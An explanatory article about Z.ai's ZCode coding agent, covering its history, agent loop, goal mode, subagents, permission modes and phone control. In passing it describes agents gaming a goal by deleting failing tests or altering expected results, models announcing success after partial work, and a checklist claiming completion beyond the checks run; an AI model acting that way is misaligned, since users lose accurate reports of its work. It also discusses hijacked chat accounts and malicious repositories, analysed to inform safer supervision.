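# ZCode, Z.ai's coding agent built on GLM-5.2

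## What is ZCode, and what did Z.ai launch on July 1, 2026?

ZCode is a free desktop application for writing software with an AI agent. The user opens a project folder and describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent plans the work, edits the files, runs the code and checks the result. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes both the application and the GLM language models that normally power it. Z.ai launched ZCode internationally on July 1, 2026, a few weeks after releasing its GLM-5.2 model, as a cheaper rival to products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In September, ZCode was found to have been packaging users' whole project folders for upload. The application has changed a good deal since its launch, and version 4.1.2, which works with the newer GLM-5.4, came out on December 1, according to Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

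### How a coding agent works

A large language model such as GLM-5.2 takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words (in English, a token averages about three quarters of a word), and AI companies meter the use of their models by the token. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. GLM-5.2's limit is one million tokens, according to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's page for the models on the code-hosting site GitHub. That is the length of several long novels, but programming work uses it up quickly because the window must hold the user's request, source files, instructions and the record of everything the agent has done so far.

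The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and rules. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. When the model's reply contains a command, the harness runs it on the user's computer, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another command.

A coding agent is an AI system that combines a model and a harness to read a project, edit files, run commands and use the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's *概述* ("Overview"), the opening page of the Chinese manual for Claude Code, lists nearly the same abilities, so the term isn't specific to Z.ai.

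Z.ai's product page, *ZCode*, shows a small example in which a user asks for a version of Gomoku, the five-in-a-row board game, in a folder named gomoku-ai. The agent first tries to look at the existing project, but a search and a directory listing both fail. It then runs `git status --short`, which lists the files that have changed since the last version saved in Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history. That command also fails, with the message "fatal: not a git repository". The harness passes the message back to the model, which infers that no application exists yet and starts to build one from scratch.

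So the model settled on a plan based on an error message, which the user didn't have to report. Its conclusion was a little hasty, because a folder can hold plenty of code without being a Git repository, and a failed listing doesn't show that the folder is empty. The harness can give the model a command's output, but the model still has to interpret it correctly.

The rest of the session follows the same pattern. After writing the game, the agent runs `node --check app.js` to check the JavaScript file for syntax errors. The command prints nothing, which means it found none. The agent then removes a web font so that the game will work offline, and finishes after about three minutes with 734 added lines across three files. In its closing message, it admits that it never opened the game in a browser. The session is a useful illustration of the mechanism, but it's poor evidence about GLM-5.2.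 Although the model menu reads "GLM-5.2", the output of the failed Git command above it is dated April 19, 2026, about eight weeks before Z.ai released that model.

In the set-up Z.ai describes in its developer documentation, on a page also titled *ZCode*, the user installs the application, signs in or pastes in an access key, and picks a GLM model from a menu. The harness then runs on the user's machine and the model runs on Z.ai's servers, so whatever the model reads has to be sent to those servers.

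Other arrangements are possible because GLM-5.2 has open weights. Z.ai has published the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their flagship models private. Closed models leave their users more dependent on the supplier, according to TechCentral.ie's *Chinese Z.ai launches ZCode, challenges Cursor and Claude Code* (2026). The term "open weights" applies only to the model, not to whether outsiders can inspect the application's code.

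### The company

Z.ai grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the world's first listed company focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The city is promoting a local firm, and the claim depends heavily on which other companies one counts.

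Z.ai's main line of models is GLM, short for General Language Model. The company was interested in agents before ZCode. When it released GLM-4.5 on July 28, 2025, it presented the model as a foundation for agent applications, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025). GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 followed, then GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

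GLM-5.2 brought Z.ai far more attention abroad. On June 26, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. The headline refers to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model shook the technology sector in 2025. Z.ai launched its harness, ZCode, internationally five days after the article, so many of the developers it was trying to reach had just heard of the model.

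### From Z Code to ZCode 3.0

The application was already half a year old. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code*, dated December 26, 2025, describes a lightweight desktop editor, then spelled "Z Code", in which developers could switch between Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini. People otherwise ran these agents, all made by other companies, by typing commands into a terminal, and Z Code gave them a graphical interface. AI Insight Log's *Z Code Unites Claude, Gemini, and Codex in a Single AI Coding Hub* describes it as an alpha release for macOS and Windows that was not meant to replace a full programming environment such as Microsoft's VS Code.

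At first, ZCode was an interface for agents made by Z.ai's competitors. The first version required users to approve risky actions such as file edits and commands, and let them edit an earlier message and rerun the conversation from there. Later versions kept both features. Development was quick, and Nero's software catalogue lists sixteen early versions, from 0.9.1 to 0.25.0.

By April 2026 the product had moved away from being a light editor. Bitdoze's *Z Code Review* describes a free application with a file manager, a terminal, a Git panel and a browser preview arranged around a chat with an agent. Z.ai already called it an "Agentic Development Environment", meaning an application organised around an agent instead of a text editor. The reviewer found the label "a mouthful" but accurate, since other tools were "editors with AI bolted on". Users could connect GLM, Claude, Kimi or DeepSeek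 models, and could scan a code to follow and steer a session from a phone. There was no Linux version.

According to the same review, Z Code still borrowed much from Anthropic's Claude Code. It loaded project instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, looked for reusable task guides in Claude Code's folders, and offered plugins from Claude Code's official marketplace. Users did not need a Claude Code subscription.

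Z.ai released ZCode 3.0 on June 13, 2026. DoNews' *智谱发布ZCode 3.0* (2026) reported that Z.ai had switched the application entirely to its own agent, the ZCode Agent, and had adapted it closely to GLM-5.2. The model became available the same day to all subscribers of the GLM Coding Plan, Z.ai's paid subscription. The release also added features such as workspaces for grouping tasks, a project knowledge base named Zread and a visual map of Git branches. The switch to its own agent seems the most important change between December and July, because a company that hosts other firms' agents has little control over what the model reads, which tools it has or when it stops. From 3.0 onwards, Z.ai controlled both the harness and the model and could tune each to the other.

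DoNews also reported that later versions would no longer support third-party agents. This claim is less certain, because the DoNews item carries a notice that an AI model generated its text, and two other sources suggest otherwise. Z.ai's documentation still advertises "multi‑framework compatibility", and *Z.ai Debuts ZCode to Compete With GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode among the AI models that the July application supports.

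Much of the conflict probably comes from confusing models with agents. Claude Code and Codex, which appear on the DevOps.com list, are agents, each with its own harness. ZCode still accepted other companies' models after 3.0 through "bring your own key", in which the user enters an access key bought from a company such as Anthropic. A Claude model connected this way runs in Z.ai's harness, without Claude Code. Some of Z.ai's documentation was also out of date. On July 1 the product page still included the claim that ZCode "combines the best AI agents with your existing tools", which fits the December editor much better than an application with one in-house agent. DoNews's account therefore looks right in substance, though "no longer maintained" is weaker than "removed", and some of the old connections may have kept working for a while.

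### The launch of July 1

Very little of the software was new on July 1. Z.ai had released the model and the in-house agent in June, and the free download, the "Agentic Development Environment" label and phone control dated from April or earlier. That day's build, version 3.2.2, was a modest update to the 3.0 release from two and a half weeks earlier. Calling the launch "international" also needs some qualification, because an English-language reviewer had been using the application in the spring.

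Z.ai did change how it presented the product. The title of the product page now read "Official Harness for GLM-5.2". In December Z.ai had promoted a choice of agents from several companies, but now it promoted ZCode as software from the maker of a much-discussed model, meant to get the most out of that model. On the *ZCode* listing on Product Hunt, a site for product launches, a commenter who had used the application since late 2025 recommended it for tuning that brings out the "true upper bound" of GLM-5.2. Comments on such sites are usually enthusiastic, and neither this one nor the slogan measures how well ZCode performs.

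Z.ai also introduced promotions that gave existing subscribers 50 per cent more usage and new users five million free tokens, Shen (2026) reported the next day in *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*.

The third change was a new Linux version, though it may have come slightly before the launch. Version 3.2.2 ran on Windows and on Macs with Apple or Intel chips, and Z.ai also offered it for Linux as a beta, or test version. ZCode had no Linux version in April, so Z.ai must have added it in the following three months.

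Z.ai describes ZCode in its documentation as a "full-featured Agentic Development Environment (ADE) designed for long‑horizon tasks". Long-horizon tasks have many steps that depend on one another, such as adding a feature that changes dozens of files, and an agent can lose track of what it did an hour earlier. The company claims that ZCode lets agents complete such tasks reliably, and on its product page it mentions "continuous planning, execution, and verification" in connection with them.

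Journalists mostly treated ZCode as similar to existing coding tools. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* described it as working much like those two products. Techzine compared it with both and with Cursor, Antigravity, Cline and OpenCode. The DevOps.com article came closest to Z.ai's view of its product, distinguishing assistants that answer one prompt at a time from software that manages a project through several stages. That distinction separates ZCode from older code-completion tools, but not from Claude Code or Codex.

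Several reports described the launch as new software, which is understandable given Z.ai's announcement. Shen described a "new tool" that helps developers build autonomous coding assistants, but ZCode is itself such an assistant, and developers use it to build other things. Chen (2026), in *China's Z.ai ramps up AI rivalry with Anthropic, OpenAI via GLM-5.2*, called it a new AI coding assistant and treated it and the model as an escalation of Z.ai's challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

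Z.ai's rivalry with Anthropic got extra attention because, in the week of the launch, Anthropic was removing hidden code from Claude Code that had tracked Chinese users. Shen reported both stories together, adding that Z.ai had been using developers' frustration with Anthropic to promote open-weight models. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's head of global operations, was more conciliatory in public, writing on X the day after the launch that competition and collaboration push everyone forward, and that the company had built ZCode by "standing on the shoulders of an incredible open developer community".

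## How does the ZCode agent carry out a programming task?

The ZCode agent carries out a task by calling the model repeatedly. The model has no memory between calls. Only the conversation and the files on disk carry over, so the model's only information about a project is the text the harness sends. Many of ZCode's features add useful text to the context window or keep useless text out of it.

### One task from prompt to report

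The harness starts the model's input with its own instructions and tool descriptions, followed by any standing instructions for the project and then the user's request. *ZCode AI Review 2026* (Dragos, 2026), a later Bitdoze review of version 3.17.2, describes a file named AGENTS.md that ZCode loads into every conversation. A user might specify the code style there, or the command that runs the tests. One copy can apply to all of a user's projects and another to the current project only. AGENTS.md has replaced the CLAUDE.md file that ZCode read in the spring. With the request, the user can attach screenshots and documents, point to a file with @, or bring in an earlier conversation with #.

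Z.ai's product page, *ZCode*, shows a short session in which a user asked for a Gomoku game against "a smart algorithm that can make strategic moves", with accurate detection of wins.

| Step | What the agent did | What the step added to the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing yet | The harness's instructions, the tool descriptions and the request |
| Inspection | Tried a search, a directory listing and `git status --short` | Three failures, the last with an error message |
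| Plan | Settled on a browser game with a rule-based opponent, turn handling and win detection | The model's own statement of the plan |
| Edits | Wrote app.js (471 lines), styles.css (200) and index.html (62) | The code, and confirmation that the harness had saved it |
| Check | Ran `node --check app.js` | The command and its empty output |
| Correction | Removed a web font, adding one line and deleting seven | The edits |
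| Report | Described the game and the one check it had run | The closing message, which remains there for follow-up requests |

The agent made its plan after the inspection because it first had to find out whether it was extending a game or starting one. The plan was modest. According to the closing message, the computer opponent scores each empty point near the stones already on the board and plays the one with the highest score. A point scores higher if it builds the computer's patterns, blocks the player's or is near the centre. The message doesn't mention looking ahead to the player's reply, so "strategic" may overstate how the opponent plays.

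The agent noticed the font while reviewing its own work and corrected it, although nothing had failed. More often, a correction starts from an error. If app.js had lacked a closing bracket, `node --check` would have printed the line where parsing stopped, and the model could have edited that line and run the check again.

The panel beside the session shows 89,000 tokens, but the 734 lines of code account for only about 7,000, at roughly ten tokens a line. The panel gives only a total, but if it counts everything the model read, most of the difference comes from the loop, because the model rereads the whole conversation on every call. If a conversation starts with *s* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the model reads *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls. With a start of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step, the model reads 190,000 tokens over ten calls and 580,000 over twenty, about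 three times as many. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but the text still takes up room in the context window.

Inspection matters much more when a project already exists. In *A deep dive into ZCode*, Copes describes running the agent with the newer GLM-5.3 model on the repository of a website with more than 1,700 posts. He asked it to look at the latest post and suggest up to four improvements. The agent read parts of the repository, waited for his approval before running a shell command, found the post and compared it with the rest of the site. It reported dead-end links, a long section without a table of contents and an inconsistent time zone. The agent had to work out for itself which files were relevant. A coding agent that picks the wrong files at this stage can write good code based on wrong assumptions about how the project works.

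### The completed checklist

Next to the Gomoku transcript, the product page shows a goal marked "Complete" with five items out of five. The items are:

- the board and its 15×15 grid
- the player's moves and win detection
- the computer opponent
- a layout that adapts to mobile screens in both orientations
- the rules text, restart buttons and guidance for an empty board

The only check in the transcript is `node --check`, which parses JavaScript without running it, so it can't confirm that a stone lands where the player clicks, that the opponent moves or that the board fits on a phone. The closing message doesn't mention the mobile layout or the rules text.

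The game may well work, but the check would miss a common kind of mistake in the win detection. A program usually looks for five in a row in four directions: across, down and along the two diagonals. If the code listed one diagonal twice and left out the other, it would still be valid JavaScript and the check would still print nothing. A player who completed five in a row on the missing diagonal would not win. The agent acknowledged this gap in its closing message, but the checklist doesn't mention it.

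The checklist and the transcript may not come from the same run. The transcript's header gives a working time of three minutes and one second, while the goal panel gives two minutes. Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository, but the Git panel shows a branch called feat/gomoku-ai. The terminal panel is open in a different folder, zcode-website. Z.ai probably assembled the display for its website from several pieces. That is normal for a product page, but it makes the display weak evidence of how ZCode decides that a goal is complete.

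The log of the demonstration dates from April, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, although The Decoder captioned an image of the demonstration as "powered by GLM-5.2". Z.ai had also not yet switched to its own agent, so another company's agent may have produced the session.

### Goal mode

An ordinary task ends when the model treats the work as done and stops issuing commands. In goal mode, the user types `/goal` followed by an objective. When the model stops, a check determines whether the agent has met the objective, and the harness starts another round if it hasn't.

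Z.ai presented this as the main part of an upgrade on August 11, 2026, but a version of it already existed in July. MCP Directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code* (2026), a review from that month, describes the `/goal` command in the 3.3 releases, with a separate verification step after each iteration. Z.ai formally launched the feature in August together with subagents, remote control and idle-time tasks, according to Yicai's *智谱宣布ZCode全面升级，四大新功能上线* (2026). The upgrade came after version 3.3 and before version 3.12.3, which appeared in mid-September.

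According to Z.ai's statement, reported by Yicai, the user first sets a clear, verifiable goal. ZCode splits it into smaller tasks, changes the code, and runs commands and tests. It then checks the files, command output and test results to decide whether it has reached the goal. If it hasn't, it begins another round. A panel shows the progress, time and results of each round.

According to Dragos, a plan, a checklist or time spent doesn't count as evidence of completion, and the goal can't be judged "complete" while any item on the to-do list is unfinished. MCP Directory reports that Z.ai calls the design "failed-closed", meaning the goal stays open unless the check gives good reason to close it. This guards against language models' common fault of announcing success after doing only most of the job.

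It is less clear how independent the check is. MCP Directory calls the verification step independent, while Dragos describes the agent itself looking at the files and test results. If the same model does the work and the checking, it may well repeat any misunderstanding of the request. A test that a person wrote beforehand avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on how the model interprets the request.

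Claude Code today has a feature similar to Goal mode, although both reviewers treat Goal mode as something it lacks. Anthropic documents a `/goal` command in which a model checks a completion condition after each turn and starts another turn if the condition isn't met. The command also stops if the model judges the condition impossible to satisfy.

ZCode's loop can also stop without success. The user can pause a goal with `/goal pause` or remove it with `/goal clear`, and stopping a running task pauses its goal. A paused goal keeps its completed rounds and tool history, and ZCode restores the goal when the user reopens a closed session. Since version 3.17.2, released on November 3, ZCode also ends repeated executions that make no progress and notifies the user, according to Releasebot.

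Before that change, a stuck agent could presumably keep running until someone noticed or the user's quota ran out. MCP Directory mentions a user who used about 55 million tokens on a single task, roughly 600 times the figure on the Gomoku panel. The new stop limits waste when an agent repeats itself, but it may not catch an agent that keeps changing the code without making progress, and it does nothing about one that finishes quickly with the wrong result. Dragos's conclusion that Goal mode is now safe to leave running overnight therefore seems too strong.

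A wrong result can pass whenever the acceptance test is weaker than what the user wants. For example, Dragos suggests trying Goal mode by asking for a README file with a project overview and telling the agent to verify that the file exists. This is a sensible way to see whether the check runs, but an agent that tested only for the file's existence would meet the goal as written even if the overview were nonsense. More rounds wouldn't help, because the loop ends as soon as the test passes.

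The wording of the goal therefore matters more than it would in a chat. Copes gives "Make the app better" as a bad goal, because no file or test result could show whether the agent had met it, which leaves the decision to the model's judgment. His good example is "Make the test suite pass", which can be checked by running the tests. But an agent could still meet that goal by deleting a failing test or changing the result it expects. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* advises users to state a measurable outcome, a way to verify it and the constraints on the work. For Gomoku, the goal might be: "All the tests in win.test.js pass, including five in a row on each diagonal, and the test file is unchanged." The user has to think of including the diagonals.

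### Subagents, workflows and worktrees

A subagent is a second agent to which the main agent hands part of a task. Suppose the main agent needs to find where a large project calculates prices. If it searches by itself, every file it opens stays in the conversation, including irrelevant ones. A subagent can do the search in its own context window and return a short answer. In an example by the programmer Simon Willison, a subagent searches the code of his blog and returns the relevant file and line numbers. Willison considers the fresh context, which doesn't use up the main agent's token limit, the main advantage of this kind of subagent.

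However, the main agent sees only the subagent's report, so it can't tell from the main conversation if the subagent missed a second place where the project calculates prices.

Z.ai formally launched subagents in ZCode with the August upgrade. Copes, who tried the application with GLM-5.3 and so no earlier than mid-August, complained that it didn't let users set up custom subagents for particular kinds of work. Both accounts can be true if ZCode had only built-in subagents at the time. By November, Dragos listed specialised agents among the things a plugin could add, which at least partly addresses Copes's complaint.

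Since version 3.19.1, released November 22, the main agent's subtasks run in the background by default, so it doesn't have to wait for each one. Version 4.1.2, released December 1, lets a background subagent continue its own task after replying. In that version, the built-in subagents also use the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash when GLM-5.4 runs the main agent and the user leaves them on their default setting. A cheaper model makes sense for searching and reading, though it can cost more than it saves if it misses something.

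The main agent normally decides when to delegate as it works, but a workflow sets this out in advance in a single script that directs several subagents. Version 3.14.0 (September 19) introduced workflows, which the user starts with the `/workflow` command. A script might send one subagent to each of thirty modules with the same instructions, then pass all the results to another subagent for review. Version 3.14.3 let the user change how many subagents work at once without stopping the run, and version 3.15.1 let the user choose a separate model for each subagent. Workflows suit jobs that divide into similar pieces, but they work poorly when one step depends on unexpected results from the step before, because the script's author has to know the steps beforehand.

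Several agents working in one folder can interfere with each other. If one is rewriting a login page while another upgrades the database library, the first may run the tests, see a failure caused by the half-finished upgrade, and start to repair code it should have left alone. A Git worktree prevents this by giving each task a separate folder and branch of the same repository. ZCode has supported worktrees for parallel tasks since version 3.18.2 (November 13), and version 4.1.2 extended them to projects on remote machines. If two agents change the same lines, somebody still has to reconcile the two versions when the branches are merged.

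### Long sessions

According to The Decoder, Z.ai claims that a window of one million tokens lets the agent handle multi-step tasks without losing context. The window postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. Releasebot lists a fix in version 3.16.2, dated October 20, for conversations that stopped responding after they reached the context limit, so some users were evidently filling the window.

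When a conversation nears the limit, the harness has to shorten it, usually by compaction. The model summarizes the older part, and the conversation continues from that summary and the most recent messages. Copes describes a Claude Code setting that lets a user running GLM-5.3 there delay the summary until the conversation has used more of its million tokens. ZCode presumably needs something similar for sessions that run all night.

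Compaction tends to keep the outline of the work and lose details. A summary might record that the agent fixed the payment module but omit the exact error message, or the user's instruction three hours earlier not to change a certain function. A rule that must hold for the whole job is safer in AGENTS.md or in the goal than in a passing comment. Before version 4.0.0, dated November 23, a conversation also occasionally lost its context when the user switched to another model or provider.

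Other changes reduce what goes into the context window. Tool descriptions take up space even when the agent never uses the tools, and version 3.14.3 fixed a workflow tool that was taking up too much space. Version 3.16.2 added tool search, which lets the agent find and load a tool only when it needs one. Since version 4.1.2, ZCode no longer puts entire PDFs of more than ten pages into the conversation, and the model instead reads individual pages as needed.

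### Skills, plugins, MCP and the browser

Skills and MCP connections extend the agent in different ways. A skill is a Markdown file that explains how to do a particular job, such as preparing a team's release. It adds instructions to the context when the job comes up, so the user doesn't have to type them each time, but it gives the agent no new abilities. Dragos found that ZCode 3.17.2 still kept skills in folders named after Claude, either for a single project or for all of a user's projects. Since version 3.19.1, adding or removing a skill during a session takes effect immediately.

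The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Through an MCP server for a database, the agent can look up the real column names instead of guessing them from the code. The harness passes the model's request to the server and adds the answer to the conversation, as it does with the output of a command. Dragos lists four services that Z.ai supplies this way: web search, a reader that extracts the content of web pages, Zread for summarising repositories, and Visual Understanding for analysing images. Visual Understanding was particularly useful for models that read only text. GLM-5.4, which arrived in ZCode with version 4.0.0, can process images itself.

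Before version 3.17.2, users needed Node, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, on the same computer to set up MCP servers. Since version 3.19.1, the servers have started in the background so that the application opens faster.

Plugins are packages that can contain skills, commands, MCP connections and other components. Some add a language server, a program that finds function definitions and type mismatches for the agent. Others add hooks, which run a fixed action whenever a certain event occurs, such as formatting a file after every edit. A hook is more dependable than a written instruction to format the file, because the harness runs the hook automatically, while the model may not follow the instruction. Version 3.16.2 added a marketplace for finding and managing plugins.

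Of the additions to ZCode, the built-in browser would have made the most difference to the Gomoku session. According to Dragos, it offered only a passive preview when ZCode launched. By version 3.17.2, a plugin called Browser Use, on by default, let the agent open pages, click, fill in forms, scroll and take screenshots. It came with a skill for testing a user interface step by step. In version 4.1.2 the agent can also control the user's own Chrome or Edge. An agent with these tools could open the game, place five stones along each diagonal in turn and check whether the game announces a win. It will run this test only if the goal or a skill calls for it, or if the model initiates it unprompted. A goal that requires only valid JavaScript doesn't call for this test.

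## How do users supervise the agent and limit what it can do?

ZCode users control the agent mainly through permission modes. A mode determines when the harness asks the user before carrying out an edit or command the model has requested. Users can also review and undo file changes, and follow a task from a phone.

### Permission modes

The user switches modes from a menu or by pressing Shift+Tab in the message box. MCP Directory in July 2026 and Dragos in November listed the same five modes, but Copes found only four, with slightly different names.

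| Mode | Name in Copes's menu | File edits | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm Before Changes | Ask before changes | Need approval each time | Need approval each time |
| Plan Mode | Plan mode | None until the user approves a plan | None until the user approves a plan |
| Default Mode | Not in the menu | "Balanced" confirmations | "Balanced" confirmations |
| Auto Edit | Edit automatically | No approval | Need approval |
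| Full Access | Full access | Minimal interruptions | Minimal interruptions |

The name suggests that new tasks start in Default Mode, but this is uncertain because Copes's menu doesn't list it, so it's worth checking the menu before the first task. Copes recommends starting with "Ask before changes" and moving to automatic edits once the user trusts the agent on that project.

None of the modes seems to restrict what the agent can read. Copes was using the strictest one when the agent read parts of his repository without asking. So that mode protects a project from unwanted changes but doesn't keep its contents private from whoever runs the model.

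The reviewers describe no separate setting for network access either. A command that sends data out, such as `git push`, presumably falls under the same rule as any other command. The built-in browser has its own permissions. Since version 3.15.1 (October 12), it has asked the user before granting a website permissions such as camera access. According to Releasebot, earlier versions allowed such requests by default.

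ZCode runs some commands without asking for approval. Version 3.19.1 let more read-only commands run this way in the Windows command line, so the harness evidently sorts commands by risk. This spares users many unnecessary prompts, but a read-only command can still do harm. For example, printing a file of passwords sends the passwords to the model.

It is unclear which commands always need approval. Tech Growth's *What Is ZCode?*, which summarises Z.ai's documentation, mentions confirmation for "sensitive commands and high-permission actions" but doesn't list them. Version 3.15.1 changed "Autonomous Mode" so that dangerous commands need confirmation, but neither reviewer lists a mode of that name. It may be Full Access, which Copes describes as removing "more confirmations" rather than all of them.

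Users shouldn't rely on Full Access to ask before running a dangerous command, because the harness may recognise danger only when it shows in the command itself. `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, is easy to spot, but `python migrate.py` looks the same whether the script adds a column to a database or deletes every customer record.

When the harness prompted Copes to approve a command, he could allow it once, allow that pattern of command for the whole project, or refuse. Allowing a pattern reduces repeated prompts, but it can permit more than the user expects. If a user allows `npm test` for a project and also lets the agent edit files freely, the agent can change what the tests do and run the new version without a prompt.

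Since version 3.14.0 (September 19), users have also been able to grant full access directly from the approval dialog, and since version 3.18.2 ZCode can remember that choice. This is convenient, but it makes the loosest setting easy to choose just when a user is most tired of prompts.

Before version 3.17.2 (November 3), Plan Mode was less restrictive than described. High-risk operations could still run in it, and subagents didn't always have the same restrictions as the main session. Scripts inside custom commands could also run without confirmation.

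Other weaknesses lay outside the modes. Until version 4.1.2 (December 1), opening a repository with certain Git settings could start other programs. Until version 3.19.1, ZCode could run code from an iOS project while identifying the project's type. A malicious repository might have exploited either fault before the agent requested anything. The modes also did not stop the application's own background activity, including the silent uploads that *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) documented in September.

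### Reviewing and undoing changes

ZCode creates a checkpoint, a saved state of the project's files, with every message. According to Dragos, the user can view the files that changed in an exchange, undo the latest exchange, or return to the state after any earlier message. The Git panel marks modified files and lets the user commit them (save a version to the Git history), switch branches and browse past commits.

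Version 4.1.2 keeps the changes from the agent's latest round ready for review. It also lets users choose whether to revert the files or leave them as they are when they edit and resend an earlier message. Leaving them makes sense if the first attempt was nearly right.

Copes advises using Git in every mode, which seems right even with checkpoints. A commit made before the task gives the user a version to return to that doesn't depend on ZCode. Comparing the project with that commit also shows changes made by commands, such as a formatter that rewrites fifty files. It's unclear whether checkpoints catch all of those changes. However, Git doesn't save files it has been set to ignore, which often include local settings and passwords.

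Both methods restore only files. They can't restore rows that the agent deleted from a database or recall a message it sent. If the agent pushed code to a public repository or published a website, other people may already have copied the content. Version 3.17.2 added a plugin that publishes websites with one click. If a password was exposed in any of these ways, the user has to change it.

Undo can even break a working program. Suppose the agent renames a database column and updates the program to match. Undo restores the program's old files but leaves the column renamed, so the program queries a column that no longer exists.

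### Control from a phone

ZCode offers two kinds of phone control, and Bitdoze described both in July. With Remote Control, the user scans a QR code to open the desktop session on a phone, where they can read the agent's replies, send instructions, and confirm or stop a long task. The work still runs on the desktop, and only one phone can connect to each session.

Bot Channel connects ZCode to a chat app. Dragos lists WeChat and Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app, and says support for others had not shipped by version 3.17.2. Copes also lists Telegram. The available apps may depend on the user's region, as they do in MiniMax Code, a similar agent.

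To connect Feishu, the user creates a bot in ZCode's settings, scans a QR code and sends the bot a `/bind` command with a pairing code. Connecting WeChat only requires scanning a code. Copes reports that the user can then use the chat to check on a task, start another, change projects, switch models and select a "run mode", which appears to be the permission mode.

He also says that the code stays on the desktop, which is true of the project folder and the running session. But the user's instructions, the agent's replies and any attachments pass through the chat service, so any code they contain also passes through the chat company's servers.

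The pairing code should stop a stranger from connecting their own account to someone else's computer, but it doesn't help if the stranger takes over an account the owner has already paired. The intruder could apparently select Full Access from the chat and ask the agent to print the project's passwords. The agent would have no obvious way to tell the intruder from the owner, and approval prompts wouldn't help much if the intruder could answer them in the same chat. To stop the intruder, the owner would have to disconnect the bot or quit ZCode on the desktop.

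Remote Control is somewhat better protected. Version 3.16.2 (October 20) added account login for phones and a way to manage connected devices, which should make a lost phone easier to deal with.

Since version 3.15.1, people have been able to work with the agent in Feishu groups, which makes it less clear who is in charge. Unless ZCode accepts instructions only from approved members, anyone who joins the group could set the agent to work on the owner's computer. MiniMax tells its own users to be careful with group chats and to use chat apps for progress checks, follow-ups and "lightweight instructions", which would be a sensible limit for ZCode too.

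### Work on remote machines

ZCode can also work on a project stored on another computer through SSH, the standard way to log in to a server's command line. A page of personal notes titled *ZCode* lists Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, as another option. The notes are thin evidence of Docker support, though Releasebot records an October fix for a plugin fault "in container environments".

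What the agent can do on a remote machine depends largely on the account ZCode logs in with. Verdent, which sells a competing agent, advises users to check the official documentation for what ZCode can access there. If the account has administrator rights on a live server, one bad command could take down the service. A container that holds only a copy of the code is much safer, because the user can delete it and start again. But the agent could still damage a live database that it can reach over the network.

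Dai's *How to Use ZCode with GLM-5.2* starts with a user who leaves a long task running, loses the remote connection and no longer knows what state the agent is in. Since version 3.16.2, remote sessions have kept running when the user's own computer disconnects. This saves work, but closing a laptop no longer stops the agent. Version 3.17.2 added menu commands to stop and restart the remote service.

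### A database migration left overnight

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's full name in one database column, and the owner wants separate columns for first names and surnames. She asks the agent to write a migration script (a program that changes the structure of a database), run it on the live database and update the website, then goes to bed. The script keeps only the first and last word of each name and deletes the original column, so "Mary Ann Smith" becomes "Mary Smith".

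In Confirm Before Changes, the agent reads the project, then asks for permission to create the script. It waits for the owner to answer, possibly until the next morning. She can then read the script and could notice the mistake. If she approves it without reading, she is unlikely to catch the mistake at the next prompt, which is only for permission to run `python migrate.py`, a command that doesn't mention names.

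In Full Access, the agent might finish by 11:15. The tests pass because every customer in the test data has a two-word name. The confirmation for dangerous commands may never appear, since the command looks ordinary. In the morning the owner finds the mistake and clicks undo. This restores the old website code but not the database, so the website fails because the original column no longer exists. She needs a database backup to recover the column and the missing middle names.

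Auto Edit probably suits this job better than either. The agent can write the script and update the website's code while she sleeps, and it has to stop before it touches the database. But it may stop much earlier, for something as harmless as running the tests.

She could also use Full Access on a copy of the database, in a folder that doesn't contain the live database's password. Copes would keep Full Access for "disposable projects", while Dragos suggests combining Goal mode with Full Access or Auto Edit to reduce interruptions. She could follow both suggestions by running the overnight goal on a disposable copy.

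On a larger job, the number of prompts becomes a problem. A task with 60 edits and 40 commands could produce 100 prompts in the strictest mode and 40 in Auto Edit. At 15 seconds each, reading them would take 25 minutes in the strictest mode and 10 in Auto Edit, and the agent sits idle whenever nobody is there to answer. Phone control shortens the wait but makes people more likely to approve commands on a small screen while doing something else.

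Approval prompts protect users only if they read them. A user who approves them by habit may be little safer than in Full Access, despite the interruptions. There seem to be no published measurements of how carefully ZCode's users read the prompts, so it is hard to say how much protection the strictest mode gives in practice.

Anthropic has reduced its reliance on such prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a research preview of a mode in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic has since made it the default for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code. This suggests the company doubts the value of asking a person about every step, but a product decision is weak evidence about how people behave.

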